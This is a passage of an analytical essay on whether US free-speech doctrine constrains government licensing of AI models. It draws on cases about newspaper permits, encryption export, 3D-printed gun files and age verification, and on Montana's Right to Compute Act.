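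The Supreme Court ruled four to three in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988) that the mayor had too much discretion over newspaper permits. A newspaper that depended on street sales might endorse him before its permit came up for renewal, even if he never threatened it. If he refused a permit out of spite, a court would struggle to tell because it had no criteria to apply. The city promised that he would consider only health, safety and welfare, but the Court wanted those limits in the law or in an established practice.

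The dissenting justices thought that a city free to ban the boxes must be free to license them as it liked. In reply, the majority cited two cases about loudspeaker trucks. In 1948 the Court had struck down a rule that let a police chief decide who could use them. Seven months later it upheld a complete ban. The ban applied to the city's supporters as well as its critics, so officials couldn't use it to favour one side.

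In the cost model for AI access, a licence with good screening often does better than a ban, but this assumes that every false refusal is an honest mistake. A mayor who punishes a hostile newspaper by refusing it a licence is acting deliberately, and better information about applicants would only help him do it.

The Supreme Court didn't extend this rule to building permits, even for a newspaper's new printing plant, because they are poorly suited to censorship and officials seldom get a chance to misuse them. A government licence for a model that only writes exploits would be more like a building permit, while one for a general model, which people use to write speeches and news articles, would be more like Lakewood's licence.

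Officials have already had the kind of discretion that worried the Court. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to change the list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 "at any time", and nobody published criteria for choosing the roughly 20 customers who first got GPT-5.6 Sol. A company on either list had a reason to avoid annoying the administration. Fear of reprisal had some basis, since a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

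### Encryption as a licensed export

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only somebody with the right key can read them. Officials feared that hostile governments and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. The government put it on the list of munitions, then moved most of it to the Commerce Department's export list in 1996, but exporting it required a licence under both lists. Posting the code on the internet generally counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

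Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written as a graduate student. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told Junger that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one to send the chapter electronically.

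The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999. As the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) recounts, the judges distinguished *source code*, which programmers write and read, from *object code*, which a computer runs. The majority treated source code as expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It then applied *Freedman* and *Lakewood* and found that the licensing officials had too much discretion and too little court supervision. The dissenting judge called source code a tool because its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

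The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, to rehear the case, but the case then became moot. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code with a musical score, which most people can't read either. Because code also has a function, the court gave the government a fairly lenient test to meet. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

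By then the government had changed those rules. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code online without a licence if they told officials where to find it. Companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review, but not to those in countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Bernstein's victory put some pressure on the government, and so did American software companies, which had complained for years that foreign competitors were already selling products they couldn't.

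Restrictions on AI for cyber work are open to the same complaint once downloadable models catch up. But the security case for them is stronger, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a working exploit gives access to somebody else's computer. Bernstein and Junger also wanted to publish code they already had, so their cases would help a researcher who wants to publish her own exploit more than one who wants a company's model to write it for her.

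A developer publishing a model's weights would fall somewhere between them. Nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code, and the judges in *Bernstein* expressly left open whether even object code could be speech.

### Files that print guns

In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing working plastic guns. *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) recounts the federal dispute. In 2013 the State Department warned the company that it might have exported technical data without authorisation, and the company took the files down. It sued in 2015 and lost the early rulings, but the department settled in 2018 and approved the files for release. New rules later transferred control of most such files to the Commerce Department. As with encryption, the rules changed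 before a court decided whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

New Jersey then passed its own law, which since November 2018 has made it a crime to give someone there digital instructions for printing a gun unless that person is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and turns away New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence.

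In February 2026 the Third Circuit dismissed the company's challenge. It agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but disagreed that it covers all code. The judges noted that kicking someone in the shins communicates the concept of kicking very well, but nobody has a right to do it. They thought a musical score was a poor comparison because code, unlike a score, can carry out a task that expresses nothing.

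Judges in that circuit must now ask what kind of code is at issue, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. Defense Distributed had listed its file types without explaining which of them program a printer or what ideas they express. It had declined the trial court's offer to let it add those facts.

The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), from the company's fellow plaintiff, attributes the loss largely to "legal technicalities". Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the other side of the gun debate, treats the decision as a substantive victory. Both overstate their case. The court never decided whether the gun files are speech, so it didn't clear New Jersey's law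 of every First Amendment objection. But it did rule that people who want First Amendment protection for code must first show that the code expresses something, whereas under *Freedman* the censor must prove that a film, which everyone accepts is a form of expression, is unprotected.

Defense Distributed argues in its *Application for Extension* (2026) that the ruling conflicts with those of other circuits. The ruling differs from *Junger*, which protected source code regardless of how it was used. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the company petitioned for review on 10 August. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed one on 25 November. By 2 December the justices hadn't announced whether they would hear the case.

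### Whether a model's answer is speech

A user who wanted to challenge a government licence for an AI model could start with her own right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court thought that having to ask would deter people from reading. It based its decision on the rights of the American readers, regardless of what rights the foreign authors had. A user could similarly argue that her right to receive a model's output doesn't depend on whether the model has a right to free speech. Getting an AI licence would also require much more of her than returning a card.

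The weakness in the comparison with pamphlets is that people wrote the pamphlets. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The parties later agreed to settle. Anthropic's victory in California doesn't resolve whether a chatbot's output is speech, because that case concerned the company's public statements, not what Claude writes.

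She could also argue that the model is a tool for speaking. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, even though paper and ink are not speech. This argument is fairly strong against an order like the one in June, which took away a general model that people used for ordinary writing. It is weak against a licence requirement for GPT-6 Cyber, because a journalist who is denied that model can still write with another.

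Someone who wants code can cite *Bernstein* and *Junger*. The government would reply that she wants the code for what it does. The Third Circuit drew on an older Ninth Circuit case about a book on mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the book, which it treated as thought and expression, with an aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass. Pilots use a chart without engaging with its ideas.

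These precedents would probably give different results for different answers from the same model. Suppose again that a freelance researcher asks about a flaw in a mail server.

| What the model provides | Closest comparison | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of why the flaw exists | The mushroom book | Protected, if model output is speech at all |
| Commented source code that demonstrates the flaw to other researchers | Bernstein's algorithm | Covered, but the government faces a more lenient test |
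| A finished attack tool that runs when she clicks on it | The aeronautical chart | Little or no protection |
| An attack that the model itself carries out on a server | Kicking someone in the shins | Conduct, with no protection |

A government would do better to describe its rule as one about conduct. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because Congress had aimed at the software's capacity to decrypt a disc. It made no difference that a person had to click on the program first. This reasoning fits a rule against models that run attacks well, but not a rule against explaining how a virus evades antibodies, because the danger there comes from what the reader learns.

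A strong enough security interest can justify restricting speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, although it accepted that the ban restricted speech. The closest case to dangerous biology is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information. A court might accept a licence for pandemic-virus design on similar security grounds, but the government would struggle to defend one for a capability that users could already get elsewhere.

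The free speech argument could also help a company refuse her. If a model's answers are speech, Anthropic could claim them as its own and object to a law that forced it to provide them.

### Age checks and identity checks

Every AI licence involves an identity check, and the Supreme Court has made such checks easier to defend. A Texas law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see that material, but the Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

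The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that much depended on which test the justices chose. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the law must serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law and found that filtering software was probably a less burdensome alternative. In *Paxton* it applied intermediate scrutiny, so Texas didn't have to show that filters would fail.

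Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the law targeted minors, who have no right to this material, and burdened adults only incidentally. He wrote that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" (quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *Justices*, 2025).

A government could defend AI identity checks in the same way. It would argue that criminals have no right to help with an attack, and that the check only separates them from everyone else. But although a passport proves that someone is over 18, no document proves that she isn't planning a crime. The Court also relied on a long tradition of keeping sexual material from children. According to the Congressional Research Service, obscenity is so far the only kind of speech for which the Court has let legislatures draw different lines for adults and minors. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video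 games to minors. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the Texas law, reads *Paxton* as covering only certain sexual material.

The Congressional Research Service also describes a broader reading, under which courts apply the lenient test to any law aimed at unprotected speech, even if the law burdens other people. If courts adopt this reading, a well-designed identity check for exploit-writing models would have a good chance of being upheld.

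*Paxton* settles less about anonymity. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that adults would stay away from a website if they feared that it might sell their information, or that somebody might hack or subpoena it. Reason's *Clarence Thomas Undermines Free Speech in Porn Site Age-Verification Case* (2025) quotes the challengers' complaint that Texas had left these risks "largely unaddressed". These risks are real. In October 2025, for instance, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

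An AI licence can expose far more about a person than an age check does. A website checking age needs to know only whether a visitor is old enough, and an outside verifier can confirm that without passing on her name. An AI company that licenses users collects their names, employers and purposes, then keeps a record of what they ask. A thief who stole a penetration tester's records might get a list of her clients' unfixed security flaws. A researcher who studies her own government's spyware has even more to fear, and her safest course may be not to apply.

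AI companies could reduce the danger by having an outside verifier hold users' names, so that the companies see only numbered accounts. A company would still need a way to identify a user after an attack, perhaps through a court order, and a way to stop banned users from returning under new numbers. Splitting the records this way protects honest users against a breach at either the AI company or the verifier, but not against a government that can order both to cooperate.

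### Montana's right to compute

Some legislators don't want to wait for courts to decide whether computing is speech. Montana's governor signed a computing law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, describes the law as the first of its kind in the world.

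The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any restriction on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, online services and machine learning. The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the state can't achieve by less restrictive means. This test is essentially strict scrutiny, and it applies to permits as well as bans.

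Suppose Montana required a permit to use models that write exploits. Protecting hospitals from attack would surely count as a compelling interest. The Act's examples are fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data centres and risk plans for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the list isn't exhaustive. It would be harder to prove that the permit was necessary. Opponents would argue that the state could let everyone use the model and punish misuse, and Montana would need evidence that this had failed or would fail. It might have no such evidence about a new capability, and so lose when it most wanted to act. A permit that excluded everyone without an employer would be even harder to defend, because the state would have to explain why closer monitoring of freelancers wouldn't be enough.

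One phrase might weaken the Act. The test applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this as describing every restriction on computing, or as an extra condition that a challenger must prove. On the second reading, a user of a hosted model, who owns no hardware, would again have to argue that the model's answers are speech.

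A state that copied Montana's test would impose the same burden only on itself and its local governments. The Act doesn't bind federal officials, so it didn't protect Montanans when Fable 5 went offline in June. It doesn't bind private companies either, so a freelancer in Helena whom OpenAI excludes from Daybreak Red has no claim under it.
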